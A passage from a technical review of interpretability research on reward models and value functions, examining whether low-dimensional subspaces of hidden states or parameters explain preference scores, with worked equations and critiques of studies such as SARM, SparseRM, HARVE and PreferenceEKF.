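A sparse autoencoder provides another set of directions. It rewrites a hidden state as $h \approx \sum_i f_id_i + c$, where the $d_i$ are dictionary directions, the activations $f_i$ are mostly zero and $c$ is a constant vector. Substituting this into the reward head gives

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w_r\cdot d_i) + \text{constant},$$

so each feature has a fixed weight $w_r\cdot d_i$ that anyone can compute without running the model. If a few features had large weights and the rest had almost none, the score would have a short description. Nadaf's library includes this calculation, but Nadaf lists the experiment as still to be done.

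Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the reward model instead, so that the sum is exact. Their model, SARM, computes

$$r = \sum_i z_iw_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. Suppose three features are active, with activations 2, 1 and 0.5 and weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1. The score is

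$$2(0.8) + 1(-0.5) + 0.5(0.1) = 1.6 - 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.15.$$

Someone who objected to the second feature could set its weight to zero. This response's score would rise to 1.65, and responses without that feature would keep their scores.

Zhang and colleagues built SARM by first training an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model. They used only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features of whole passages instead of single words. They then discarded the upper half of the network, attached the autoencoder's encoder with its weights frozen, and trained the lower half and the feature weights on 80,000 comparisons. The larger model has 4,096-dimensional hidden states and 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one response.

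As in a ReLU network, each set of 192 active features has its own gradient, and together these gradients may span all 4,096 dimensions. The features active for one score therefore do not define a 192-dimensional ridge subspace for the whole model. SARM gives a short explanation of each score, which is a weaker result than finding a few directions that explain every score.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each feature based on passages that activate it. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of $+8.01\times10^{-4}$, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a weight of $-8.77\times10^{-4}$. Some labels look doubtful. The examples for a positively weighted "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about sausages and advice on living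 frugally. If the model rewarded polite closing lines, a reader relying on the "ethical considerations" label would miss that bias.

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, SARM scored 73.6 with 4.3 billion parameters. Leaderboard scores at the time were 71.8 for Skywork's reward model, which is nearly twice the size, 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 66.5 for ArmoRM. SARM was slightly worse than Skywork on factuality and safety, and about two thirds of its overall lead came from the category with several equally correct answers. Two smaller versions of SARM scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the learned features help, but random features are enough to achieve most of the score.

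SARM lacks the upper half of the layers but ranks responses at least as well as Skywork, so a Llama model can form preferences by its middle layer if it is trained to. The late appearance of the preference in Skywork is therefore specific to that model's $w_r$ rather than a general requirement.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, come closer to a ridge function in the sense of the earlier theorems. They leave the language model untouched and use a ready-made autoencoder for one of its layers. They count how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected responses, and keep the 128 features that most favour each side. The dictionary directions of these 256 features form the rows of a matrix $D$. The score is

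$$r = g(Dh),$$

where $h$ is now the hidden state at that layer and $g$ is a small network with 512 hidden units. This is a ridge function with $k$ at most 256 by construction. In Gemma-2-9B, the hidden state has 3,584 coordinates. Only $g$ is trained, which takes about 130,000 parameters. Because $g$ is nonlinear, the score is not a weighted sum of features, and no feature has a fixed weight as it does in SARM.

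Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of input matters when training on only about 1,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
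| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Reducing 3,584 coordinates to 256 lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is the best evidence in this group of studies that a modest linear subspace can be enough for predicting preferences. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues kept fewer than 128 features per side, and keeping more than 128 brought little or no benefit. But using random directions lowers accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, with a standard error of just under one point for 1,000 test pairs. The selected directions are therefore only a little better than random ones, and the test can't show that predicting preferences depends on those directions in particular.

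Projecting the hidden states onto 256 random directions lowered accuracy only from 94% to 93%. If the preference lay along a single direction and the hidden states varied equally in all 3,584 dimensions, the projection would keep about 7% of the squared signal, and accuracy would drop to about 66%. So either the hidden states vary mostly within a small subspace, which a random projection preserves, or the preference signal is repeated across many directions. In both cases, many different sets of 256 directions would predict preferences about equally well, so an investigator can't treat one successful set as the criteria the model uses.

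Liu and colleagues also used both versions to filter training data for a language model. Filtering with the 256-direction version gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better than filtering with the version that used the whole hidden state. They suggest that sparse features generalize better to text unlike the training data, but differences this small would need repeated runs to confirm.

### Preferences that no score can express

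All these methods assume that the right directions would give a good score. But people's combined preferences can be inconsistent, so some error remains with any representation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates this error from the error caused by a poor representation.

Let $\bar p$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let the score be any function of a representation $\phi$. Responses with the same $\phi$ must get the same score. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that $\phi$ can't tell apart from $(y,y')$. Then the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is exactly

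$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac pq + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. The embedding loss measures what the representation discards. The agreement cost measures how badly a score fits the preferences that remain visible.

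Their example has three responses. Two thirds of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. For any score, the differences $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$, $r(y_2)-r(y_3)$ and $r(y_3)-r(y_1)$ sum to zero, but matching the preferences would require each to equal $\log 2$, for a sum of about 2.08. The best score gives all three responses the same value, which adds 0.057 nats of loss for each pair of different responses. If $\phi$ distinguishes all three responses, all of this loss is agreement cost. If $\phi$ merges $y_1$ and $y_3$, then $\tilde p_\phi$ is $\tfrac12$ for every pair, and all of it is embedding loss.

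Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation involves a tradeoff because it lowers the embedding loss but can expose more cycles of this kind. They found this pattern in synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, where the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. In the three-response example, however, the total doesn't change. If the head can be any function and the data are unlimited, a richer representation can't raise the total, because it allows every score that a poorer one allows. Any rise must come from factors such as limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the head. The decomposition is exact, but it doesn't imply that an ideal reward model should discard information.

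Their notion of size also differs from the number of ridge directions. In the synthetic experiments, $\phi$ is a string of bits, so each additional coordinate splits the responses into finer groups. A single real-valued coordinate, however, can separate any finite set of responses if no two share a value. A single projection $a\cdot h$ could therefore have zero embedding loss, although the function needed to turn it into a sensible score might be too jagged to be useful.

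Finding more directions in $h$ can't recover the agreement lost by giving each response a single score. ArmoRM's changing weights don't help either, since they still produce a single score for each response to a given prompt. Separate scores for different people can help. Three annotators who rank the responses $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$, $(y_2, y_3, y_1)$ and $(y_3, y_1, y_2)$ together produce the two-thirds cycle, although each annotator is consistent. Three heads on the same hidden state could represent all three people, while any single head would misrepresent at least one of them on some pair.

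## Testing whether a subspace controls the score

The good results with random directions show that a subspace can predict preferences even if the reward model doesn't use it. An investigator with the weights can test directly whether the model uses a subspace, by finding active directions at one layer from gradients, changing the hidden state along them and recording the score. No published study appears to have run this test on a language reward model, so the steps below are an untested proposal. *CIVA* (2026) built a basis from the singular vectors of reward gradients in a visual control agent, but used it as a comparison for a basis derived from the agent's value function.

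### From gradients to a subspace

1. Collect prompts with several responses each, and split them by prompt into estimation, validation and test sets.
2. Run each response in the estimation set through the model and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state at the chosen layer. One backward pass gives the gradients at every layer.
3. Stack the $N$ gradients as the rows of an $N\times d$ matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The squared singular values divided by $N$ are the eigenvalues of the sampled gradient matrix.
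4. Let the columns of $U$ be the top $k$ right singular vectors. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $U$ captures a set share, say 90%, of the squared length of the validation gradients.
5. Fix $U$ and $k$, then intervene on the hidden states of the test set.

By Constantine and Gleich's rule of thumb, estimating 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions takes at most about 1,300 gradients, so computation is no obstacle. Step 4 uses gradients that were not used for estimation because, for any reward model, 1,000 estimation gradients lie entirely in the span of their top 1,000 singular vectors.

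The investigator also has to choose which token positions to test. The head reads only the final token, but at earlier layers the score also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, because later attention sublayers use them. One option is to stack the gradients from all positions and look for a single subspace that fits them all. Testing only the final token is simpler, but becomes less informative the earlier the layer. The final token is often the same end-of-message marker for every response, so right after the embedding its hidden state contains nothing about the response.

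Some directions may affect only the part of the score that depends on the prompt alone, which comparisons leave undetermined. An investigator can give these directions less weight by multiplying each gradient by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ before stacking, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states around the mean for their prompt. This shrinks the gradients along directions in which responses to the same prompt hardly differ. Later projections must use the same rescaled coordinates.

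### How the rank grows below the head

At the head's input, every gradient is $w_r$ and the rank is 1, so we already know the result of a test there. It is more interesting to measure how quickly the rank grows as we move to earlier layers.

It grows a little at the final normalisation. For the score $\sqrt d\,(w\cdot u)/\|u\| + b$, the gradient with respect to $u$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|u\|}\Big(w - \frac{w\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u\Big).$$

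The gradient now depends on $u$, and 1,000 responses can produce a matrix of rank 1,000. But if $c$ is the cosine between $w$ and $u$, the share of the gradient's squared length outside the direction of $w$ is exactly $c^2$, so a cosine of 0.1 puts only 1% outside. Counting non-zero singular values would therefore be misleading here, so step 4 uses a share of squared length.

A nonlinear block can add directions that matter. Suppose the last block turns $h$ into $u = h + (a\cdot h)(b\cdot h)\,w$, where $a$, $b$ and $w$ are orthonormal, and ignore the normalisation. Then

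$$r = w\cdot u = w\cdot h + (a\cdot h)(b\cdot h), \qquad \nabla r = w + (b\cdot h)\,a + (a\cdot h)\,b.$$

With standard normal $h$, the gradient matrix is $ww^\top + aa^\top + bb^\top$, which has three equal eigenvalues. If $a$ tracks a confident tone and $b$ tracks correctness, this block raises the score for confidence only when the answer is correct, but it requires two more directions.

The gradient below a block is $J(x)^\top$ times the gradient above it, where $J(x)$ is the block's matrix of derivatives for response $x$. If $J$ were the same for every response, the rank of the gradients across responses could not grow. The rank therefore grows only where $J$ varies between responses, and it would grow a lot in a reward model that applied different criteria in different contexts. If ten directions still captured 90% of the gradients' squared length halfway down the network, that would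 be a substantial finding about how the upper half computes the score.

### Keeping the subspace and removing it

Gradients describe small steps, while real responses are far apart, so the subspace needs a test with large changes. Let $P = UU^\top$, and let $m$ be the mean hidden state of the sampled responses to a prompt. For a response with hidden state $h$, the investigator runs the upper layers on two altered states:

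$$h_{\text{keep}} = m + P(h-m), \qquad h_{\text{remove}} = h - P(h-m).$$

The state $h_{\text{keep}}$ tests sufficiency by keeping the response's own component inside the subspace and replacing the rest with the average. The state $h_{\text{remove}}$ tests necessity by replacing the component inside the subspace with the average and keeping the rest. If the score were an exact ridge function of $h$ with its ridge subspace inside the span of $U$, then $h_{\text{keep}}$ would get the original score, and $h_{\text{remove}}$ would get the same score for every response to the prompt.

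Both tests are needed because coordinates can be redundant. Suppose two coordinates $p$ and $q$ are equal in every real response and average zero for each prompt, and the score is $p+q$. Keeping only $p$ halves every score, as does removing $p$, but neither changes the ranking of responses. Judged by ranking accuracy, $p$ is therefore sufficient but unnecessary. The active direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, passes both tests because keeping only that direction preserves the score and removing it reduces the score to zero.

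Reward models probably have redundancy of this kind, given how well 256 random directions predicted preferences. Good performance after keeping only a few hundred directions would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that those directions control the score. Removing them is a harder test, because it has to destroy the ranking while leaving thousands of other directions untouched.

At a middle layer, replacing the whole final-token state by $m$ may change the score only partly, because later layers can still read the same information from earlier tokens. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends using whole-state patching as the reference for the size of an effect. If replacing the whole state removed 40% of the variance in scores and replacing only the part in the subspace removed 38%, the subspace would account for nearly all of the state's effect.

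Both altered states may be unlike anything the upper layers received in training. Keeping 16 of 4,096 directions sets the other 4,080 to average values, a combination that no real response has. It also shortens the vector, and if the length falls from 64 to 32, the next normalisation doubles what remains. The score could then change because of the rescaling alone, so the investigator should repeat the test with the altered state restored to its original length.

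### Subspaces of equal size as controls

On average, a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains $k/d$ of a $d$-dimensional vector's squared length, which is 0.2% for $k=8$ and $d=4{,}096$. Removing that component barely changes the hidden state, so almost any deliberately chosen subspace will appear to have a large effect by comparison. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), two-dimensional subspaces learned for particular categories had effects 24 to 319 times as large as those of random subspaces. *RiDEx* (2026) found the same contrast in image reward models, whose scores responded to steps along their own gradients but barely to random ones.

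The top $k$ principal components of the hidden states are a tougher control. They contain as much variance as any $k$ directions can, so removing them moves the state about as far as removing $k$ directions can. If removing the gradient subspace changes the score more while moving the state less, the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference.

Removing a subspace should also affect only the behavior it is thought to control. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line. Removing the subspace for that count from an early layer greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count inside a six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter where the model broke lines. A comparable test for a reward model would be to remove a supposed length direction and check whether this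 changes comparisons between long and short answers but not other comparisons.

### Editing the head of a reward model

The nearest experiment on actual reward models works only at the last layer. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, assembled 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, most of them rewritten from the good response to keep its length and structure. For each of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, they picked the three or four kinds of professional-domain flaw that it handled worst. They took the pairs in which the model wrongly preferred the flawed response and averaged the differences in the last hidden state, which gave one direction per kind of flaw. If $P$ projects onto the span of these directions, the edited head is

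$$w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r.$$

The eight models correctly ranked an average of 86.2% of new pairs with the targeted flaws, up from 62.3%. The paper's text gives the gain as 21.1 points, but its per-model results average 24.0. The text also reports improvement on the untargeted flaws for every model, but in the results three models got worse by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

Setting $\alpha=1$ would remove the head's component in the subspace, but the chosen values ran from 1.10 to 2.50, which reversed it. At $\alpha=2.5$, the component becomes $-1.5$ times what it was, so the model now penalises what it used to reward. Since the directions are average differences between flawed and good responses, subtracting more of them amounts to adding a simple classifier for those flaws. The gain shows that such a classifier works on new pairs, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain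 at $\alpha=1$.

Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that reward hacking has a multidimensional structure in the hidden states. Their edit can't support this conclusion, because $Pw_r$ is a single vector however many directions go into $P$. They also report that the average cosine between $w_r$ and the flaw directions rises from $-0.05$ to $0.24$ when they use only the pairs for which the model scored the flawed response higher. Those are the pairs for which $w_r\cdot(h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}})$ is positive, so selecting them guarantees a positive average.

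### Three subspace experiments in language models

Outside reward models, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the gradient procedure. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. The paper's vectors were meant to push four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters, towards judging a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. The letters A, B and C stood for the three answers. When Gao, Peng and colleagues reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly kept pushing the models towards the original letter instead of the intended judgement.

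To locate this letter effect, they computed gradients of the differences between the letters' logits (the model's raw output scores) at about three quarters of the network's depth. They used up to 192 training prompts per model, scaled each gradient to unit length, stacked the gradients and took the top singular vectors. They chose the smallest rank among 2, 4, 8 and 16 that captured 90% of the squared length of validation gradients. This rank was 4 for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen.

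These ranks are the best available hint of what we might find in a reward model. Three letters have two independent differences, so the lowest possible rank with a linear readout is 2, compared with 1 for a reward score. Going back through the last quarter of the network raised the rank only to between 4 and 16. However, all the prompts shared one template and asked for the same kind of judgement. A reward model scores essays, code and refusals, and its gradients would probably span more directions over such a varied reference distribution.

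On test prompts, the part of the steering vector inside the subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the part outside produced 1.0%. Random vectors of matching length inside the same subspace changed the answer probabilities almost as much overall but produced only about 4% of the letter effect, so the direction within the subspace also mattered.

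Some of this concentration is built into the method, because the gradients pick out the directions along which small steps change the letters. Gao and colleagues checked how far that reasoning extends by comparing first-order predictions with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.96 at a quarter of the steering strength they used and 0.83 at full strength. Their test splits up an added vector and leaves the model's own hidden state in place, so it doesn't show that the model's usual choice between the letters depends only on these directions.

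Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, intervened on the model's own states in both directions. They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They trained it on mathematics in the direct mode and suspected that it improved because training revived the reasoning mode. At each layer, they built an eight-dimensional subspace using only the original model. They compared its hidden states in the two modes on the same text, then took the average difference and seven further directions in which that difference varied.

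While one model generated an answer, the other processed the same tokens. The researchers swapped only the components inside the subspace, at every position in 35 of the 36 layers. Training had raised accuracy on 90 competition problems from 18.9% to 41.1%. The table gives the share of this gain that each swap removed from the trained model or transferred to the original one.

| Eight-dimensional subspace | Gain removed | Gain transferred |
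|---|---|---|
| Difference between modes | 75% | 50% |
| Principal components | 22% | 25% |
| Random | −3% | 10% |

With two attempts per problem, each share has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points if the attempts are independent. The removal result is convincing despite this error, but the difference between transferring 50% and 25% could be chance. Zhu, Liu and colleagues fixed the dimension and the layers before seeing any results, so they could not have picked the best of many subspaces. Eight dimensions in each of 35 layers add up to 280 coordinates per token, so the result is less compact than "eight-dimensional" suggests. Swapping just the average difference removed only 22% of the gain.

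*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) provides weaker evidence. It compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 preference pairs, measuring the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's layer-9 states into the base model had a mean effect of 160.3 on this difference. Copying in a reconstruction of those states from their top four singular components had an effect of 161.6.

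According to the text, these four components contain about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the table is right, the reconstruction was nearly the complete state, so it had to work. The only controls were Gaussian noise and states copied from the base model into itself. Without another rank-4 subspace for comparison, the result can't show that these components are special. Copying whole layers the other way, from the base model into the tuned one, changed little, which Chaudhury interprets as a one-way flow of information. By the two tests, the tuned states were sufficient to shift the preference, but no single layer of them was necessary.

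None of these three studies measures a reward score. They measure a preference between letters, success at mathematics and a difference in log-probability.

### When attribution and patching disagree

For each of the 64 attention and MLP sublayers of Skywork and ArmoRM, Nadaf compared the sublayer's contribution along $w_r$ with the effect of activation patching on the reward score (replacing the sublayer's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one). The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of the two quantities, where 1 would mean that they order the sublayers identically.

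| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation behind these means comes from a single preference pair, the first one for that quality, though Nadaf's abstract reports the means right after describing tests on about 695 pairs per model. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, so 695 pairs would have taken two weeks per model. Six correlations are enough to show that attribution can fail to predict patching effects, but too few to tell whether the two are typically negatively correlated or uncorrelated.

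Contributions and patching effects disagreed widely in Skywork's helpfulness pair. The last three MLPs made the largest contributions, but patching late MLPs changed almost nothing. Patching had the largest effects at the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09).

Nadaf explains this by redundancy, arguing that other paths compensate when a late component changes, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early one. The claim about early components is plausible and would hold even without redundancy, because patching an early MLP also changes what later blocks write along $w_r$, and attribution assigns that contribution to the later blocks.

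However, compensation by later components can't explain the result for the last MLP. Its output goes straight into the residual stream, and only the final normalisation and the head come after it. Replacing its output at the final token with the output from the rejected response's final token should therefore change the score by 5.60, its contribution to the difference, apart from the effect of the normalisation's rescaling.

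The way the library aligns the two responses is a better explanation. It copies activations position by position along what Nadaf calls the shared prefix. This prefix must extend into the responses, where the same position holds different words, because the two runs are identical over the prompt and patching only there would do nothing. If the preferred response is longer, the copying stops before its final token, so patching the last MLP has no effect on the score. If it is shorter, its final token receives an output computed for a word in the middle of the rejected response.

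Mismatched positions also make unnatural hidden states likely. After a patch to the first MLP, each position combines one word's embedding with the MLP output for another. A patch that only made the preferred response look like the rejected one should change the score by about the gap between their scores. The first-MLP patch changed it by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses. Unless this pair's gap was far above average, the patched state was probably unlike that of either response. Nadaf acknowledges that patching can produce such states. The library includes a patcher that flags them by their distance from normal activations, but the comparison used the ordinary one.

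Redundancy may still matter for components a few blocks from the end, but we can't distinguish it from misalignment with these data. Zhu, Liu and colleagues avoided misalignment by running both models on the same tokens. With two different responses, an investigator could patch only the final token, which is often the same marker in both. Patching the last MLP would then be a way to check the code, because the effect has to match the MLP's attribution once normalisation is taken into account. The subspace test has a similar check at the head's input, where keeping only the direction of $w_r$ must reproduce every score exactly.

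## Low-dimensional value functions and preference models

Instead of searching a trained network for a small subspace, a developer can build one in before training and see whether the network still learns. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tried this on agents that play games and control simulated robots. In each agent, an encoder turns the state into a feature vector $z$ with $D$ coordinates, and small networks called heads use these features to estimate values and choose actions. Todorov and Sabatelli drew a random $D\times k$ matrix $B$ with orthonormal columns, kept it fixed, and gave the heads only

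$$h = B^\top z.$$

The encoder before this bottleneck and the heads after it were trained as usual. Whatever the heads learn, their output is an exact ridge function of $z$ with at most $k$ directions.

### How narrow the bottleneck can be

For each agent, the table gives one value of $k$ at which it performed worse than an agent with no bottleneck and one at which it performed about as well.

| Tasks | Encoder width $D$ | Fell short at $k$ | Did as well at $k$ |
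|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control (CartPole, Acrobot) | 128 | 1 | 2 |
| MinAtar (simplified Atari games) | 256 | – | 1 to 3 |
| Atari: Double Dunk | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Atari: Battle Zone | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Atari: Name This Game | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Atari: Phoenix, Q*bert | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| MuJoCo robots: Reacher | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| MuJoCo robots: HalfCheetah | 256 | 4 | 14 |
| MuJoCo robots: Pusher | 256 | 2 | 16 |
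| MuJoCo robots: Humanoid | 256 | 6 | 18 |

For Atari and MuJoCo, the last column gives values at or above the threshold, so the true minimum may be lower. Even so, 128 dimensions for Phoenix and Q*bert is a quarter of the encoder's width, which is much less compression than in the other tasks. Todorov and Sabatelli also trained one agent on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and it did slightly better with $k=24$ than without a bottleneck. They say they chose the smallest dimension that matched the baseline in each family of tasks, but for Meta-World they report results only for 24, so readers can't see how performance changes below it.

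The Double Dunk result is probably an artefact of layer normalisation, which the Atari agents apply after the projection. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the $k$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which turns any single number into 0 and almost any pair of numbers into $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. The heads would therefore receive no information about the screen when $k=1$, and one bit when $k=2$, enough to choose between at most two actions. So a very simple strategy must match the baseline in that game.

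Todorov and Sabatelli prove that the bottleneck does no harm in principle if the optimal value function is linear in the encoder's features, $V^*(s)=\Theta^*\phi(s)$, and $k$ is at least the rank of $\Theta^*$. But the value of a state is a single number, so $\Theta^*$ has one row and its rank is at most 1. The theorem would then allow $k=1$ in every task, so it can't explain why Humanoid needs more. Humanoid may need more partly because the heads also have to choose actions, and some bottlenecks may be harder to train through.

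They take the good results at small $k$ as indirect evidence that value functions are nearly linear and low-rank in the learned features. However, the encoder trains with the bottleneck in place, so it can compute any nonlinear summary that fits in $k$ numbers. The experiment shows that an agent can learn the task through $k$ numbers, but not that an agent trained without a bottleneck depends on only $k$ directions.

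The bottleneck coordinates also turned out to be hard to interpret. Todorov and Sabatelli plotted them for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and Freeway, a road-crossing game. The states lay close to a thin, curved shape along which the estimated value changed smoothly, but the axes did not correspond to meaningful factors of the environment. There was no reason to expect that they would, because $B$ is random. For any other orthonormal $B'$, the encoder could output $z' = B'B^\top z$, and the heads would receive the same numbers as before:

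$$B'^\top z' = B'^\top B'B^\top z = B^\top z.$$

Any random subspace of the same dimension therefore works equally well, and knowing which one the agent uses reveals nothing about the task.

Orthogonality may matter less than the paper suggests. When Todorov and Sabatelli used a matrix of independent standard normal entries on Humanoid, with $k=8$, the features grew rapidly and performance dropped. With $D=256$, the columns of such a matrix are nearly orthogonal, but each has a length of about 16. $B^\top B$ is then roughly $256I$, so plain gradient descent would take steps about 256 times as large in the map from features to bottleneck. Dividing the matrix by 16 would have separated the effect of scale from that of orthogonality.

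### One task and all tasks

The Humanoid agent needs at most 18 dimensions because it has one reward to maximise. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, examine forward-backward representations, which researchers train before anyone has chosen a reward. The method approximates the successor measure of a policy, a matrix $M$ with a row and a column for every state-action pair. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the discounted share of future time that an agent starting at pair $i$ spends at pair $j$. If the vector $r$ lists the reward for each pair, the values are

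$$Q = Mr,$$

up to a constant factor of $1-\gamma$.

Suppose a policy moves through three pairs in a fixed cycle, and the discount factor is $\tfrac12$. Then

$$M = \frac17\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1\\1&4&2\\2&1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the reward $(7,0,0)$, the values are $(4,1,2)$. Storing them takes one number per pair, so one coordinate is enough for this task. For the reward $(0,7,0)$, the values are $(2,4,1)$, and two coordinates are enough for every mixture of the two rewards. Adding the reward $(0,0,7)$, with values $(1,2,4)$, raises the number of coordinates needed to three, because none of the three value vectors is a linear combination of the other two.

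In general, $M$ is invertible, so the values for a set of rewards under a fixed policy have the same rank as the rewards. The values for ten tasks can therefore be represented with at most ten coordinates, however many states there are, but representing the values for all possible rewards takes as many coordinates as there are state-action pairs. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 65,536 pairs, and an environment with continuous states has infinitely many.

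Zheng and colleagues prove that a forward-backward representation can be exact only if its dimension is at least this large. With a smaller dimension, the error in the optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. In the three-pair example, suppose a two-dimensional representation records only $r_1$ and $r_2+r_3$. Both are zero for the reward $(0,7,-7)$, just as they are for the zero reward, so the representation predicts zero everywhere, while the true values are $(1,2,-3)$. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 multiplies the error by 1,000. If rewards have a fixed maximum size, the error is bounded.

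Even when $M$ has full rank, some directions can matter more than others. If the transition matrix has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $M$ has the eigenvalue $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is 1 for $\lambda=1$, 0.02 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.01 for $\lambda=0$. Patterns of reward that average out after a few steps therefore have little effect on long-run value, and a low-rank approximation might do well on rewards without such patterns. Zheng and colleagues' simplified version of the method, which also has a finite dimension, was the best or nearly the best of seven methods on five of ten groups of control tasks.

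A trained reward model supplies a single reward, so the rank result doesn't prevent its value function from being compact. The rank result would matter for a representation meant to serve any reward specified later.

### A subspace of parameters

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a low-dimensional subspace for a different purpose, which is to track how uncertain a reward model is. Their method, PreferenceEKF, chooses which pair of trajectories an annotator should compare next. A good choice depends on what the model doesn't yet know, but tracking uncertainty over every parameter takes too much memory. A reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, and their covariance matrix has 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik restrict the parameters $\theta$ to

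$$\theta(z) = Az + \theta_*,$$

where $z$ has 200 coordinates, which reduces the covariance matrix to 40,000 entries. They first train the whole network on a small set of comparisons. The final weights become $\theta_*$, and a singular value decomposition of the weights recorded during training gives $A$.

An extended Kalman filter then maintains a normal distribution over $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first trajectory, $g$ the gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$, and $V$ the assumed noise variance. After an answer $y$, which is 1 or 0, the standard update is

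$$K = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top\Sigma g + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - Kg^\top\Sigma.$$

For example, let $z$ be the difference in reward between the two trajectories, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $p=\tfrac12$ and $g=\tfrac14$, and with $V=\tfrac14$ the gain $K$ is 0.8. If the annotator prefers the first trajectory, the mean rises to 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.8.

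To choose the next comparison, PreferenceEKF samples 100 reward networks from this distribution and looks for a pair on which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions. If half of them give a probability of 0.9 that the first option is preferred and half give 0.1, the answer will rule out many networks, but if they all give 0.5, it will rule out none.

With 60 comparisons labeled by simulated annotators on each of 12 control tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well overall as four other methods of estimating uncertainty. It also trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of networks. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of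 a foundation model.

The 200 directions in $A$ describe changes to the weights and don't identify which input directions affect the score. For example, the reward $r_z(x)=z\|x\|^2$ has one parameter but depends equally on every direction of $x$. Conversely, a network with thousands of parameters may compute a complicated function of $x_1$ alone. As with low-rank fine-tuning, the network at $\theta_*$ may already use every input before $z$ changes the weights.

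PreferenceEKF could still help find input directions. An investigator could sample many reward networks from the distribution over $z$, compute the gradient matrix of each, and see how much the leading eigenvectors vary. If a direction appeared in only a few samples, the comparisons would not have determined it. But agreement across samples would not reliably show that the comparisons had determined a direction, because the method assigns no uncertainty to weight changes outside the 200 directions. Every sample could share a mistake already present in $\theta_*$.

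### Low-rank differences between people

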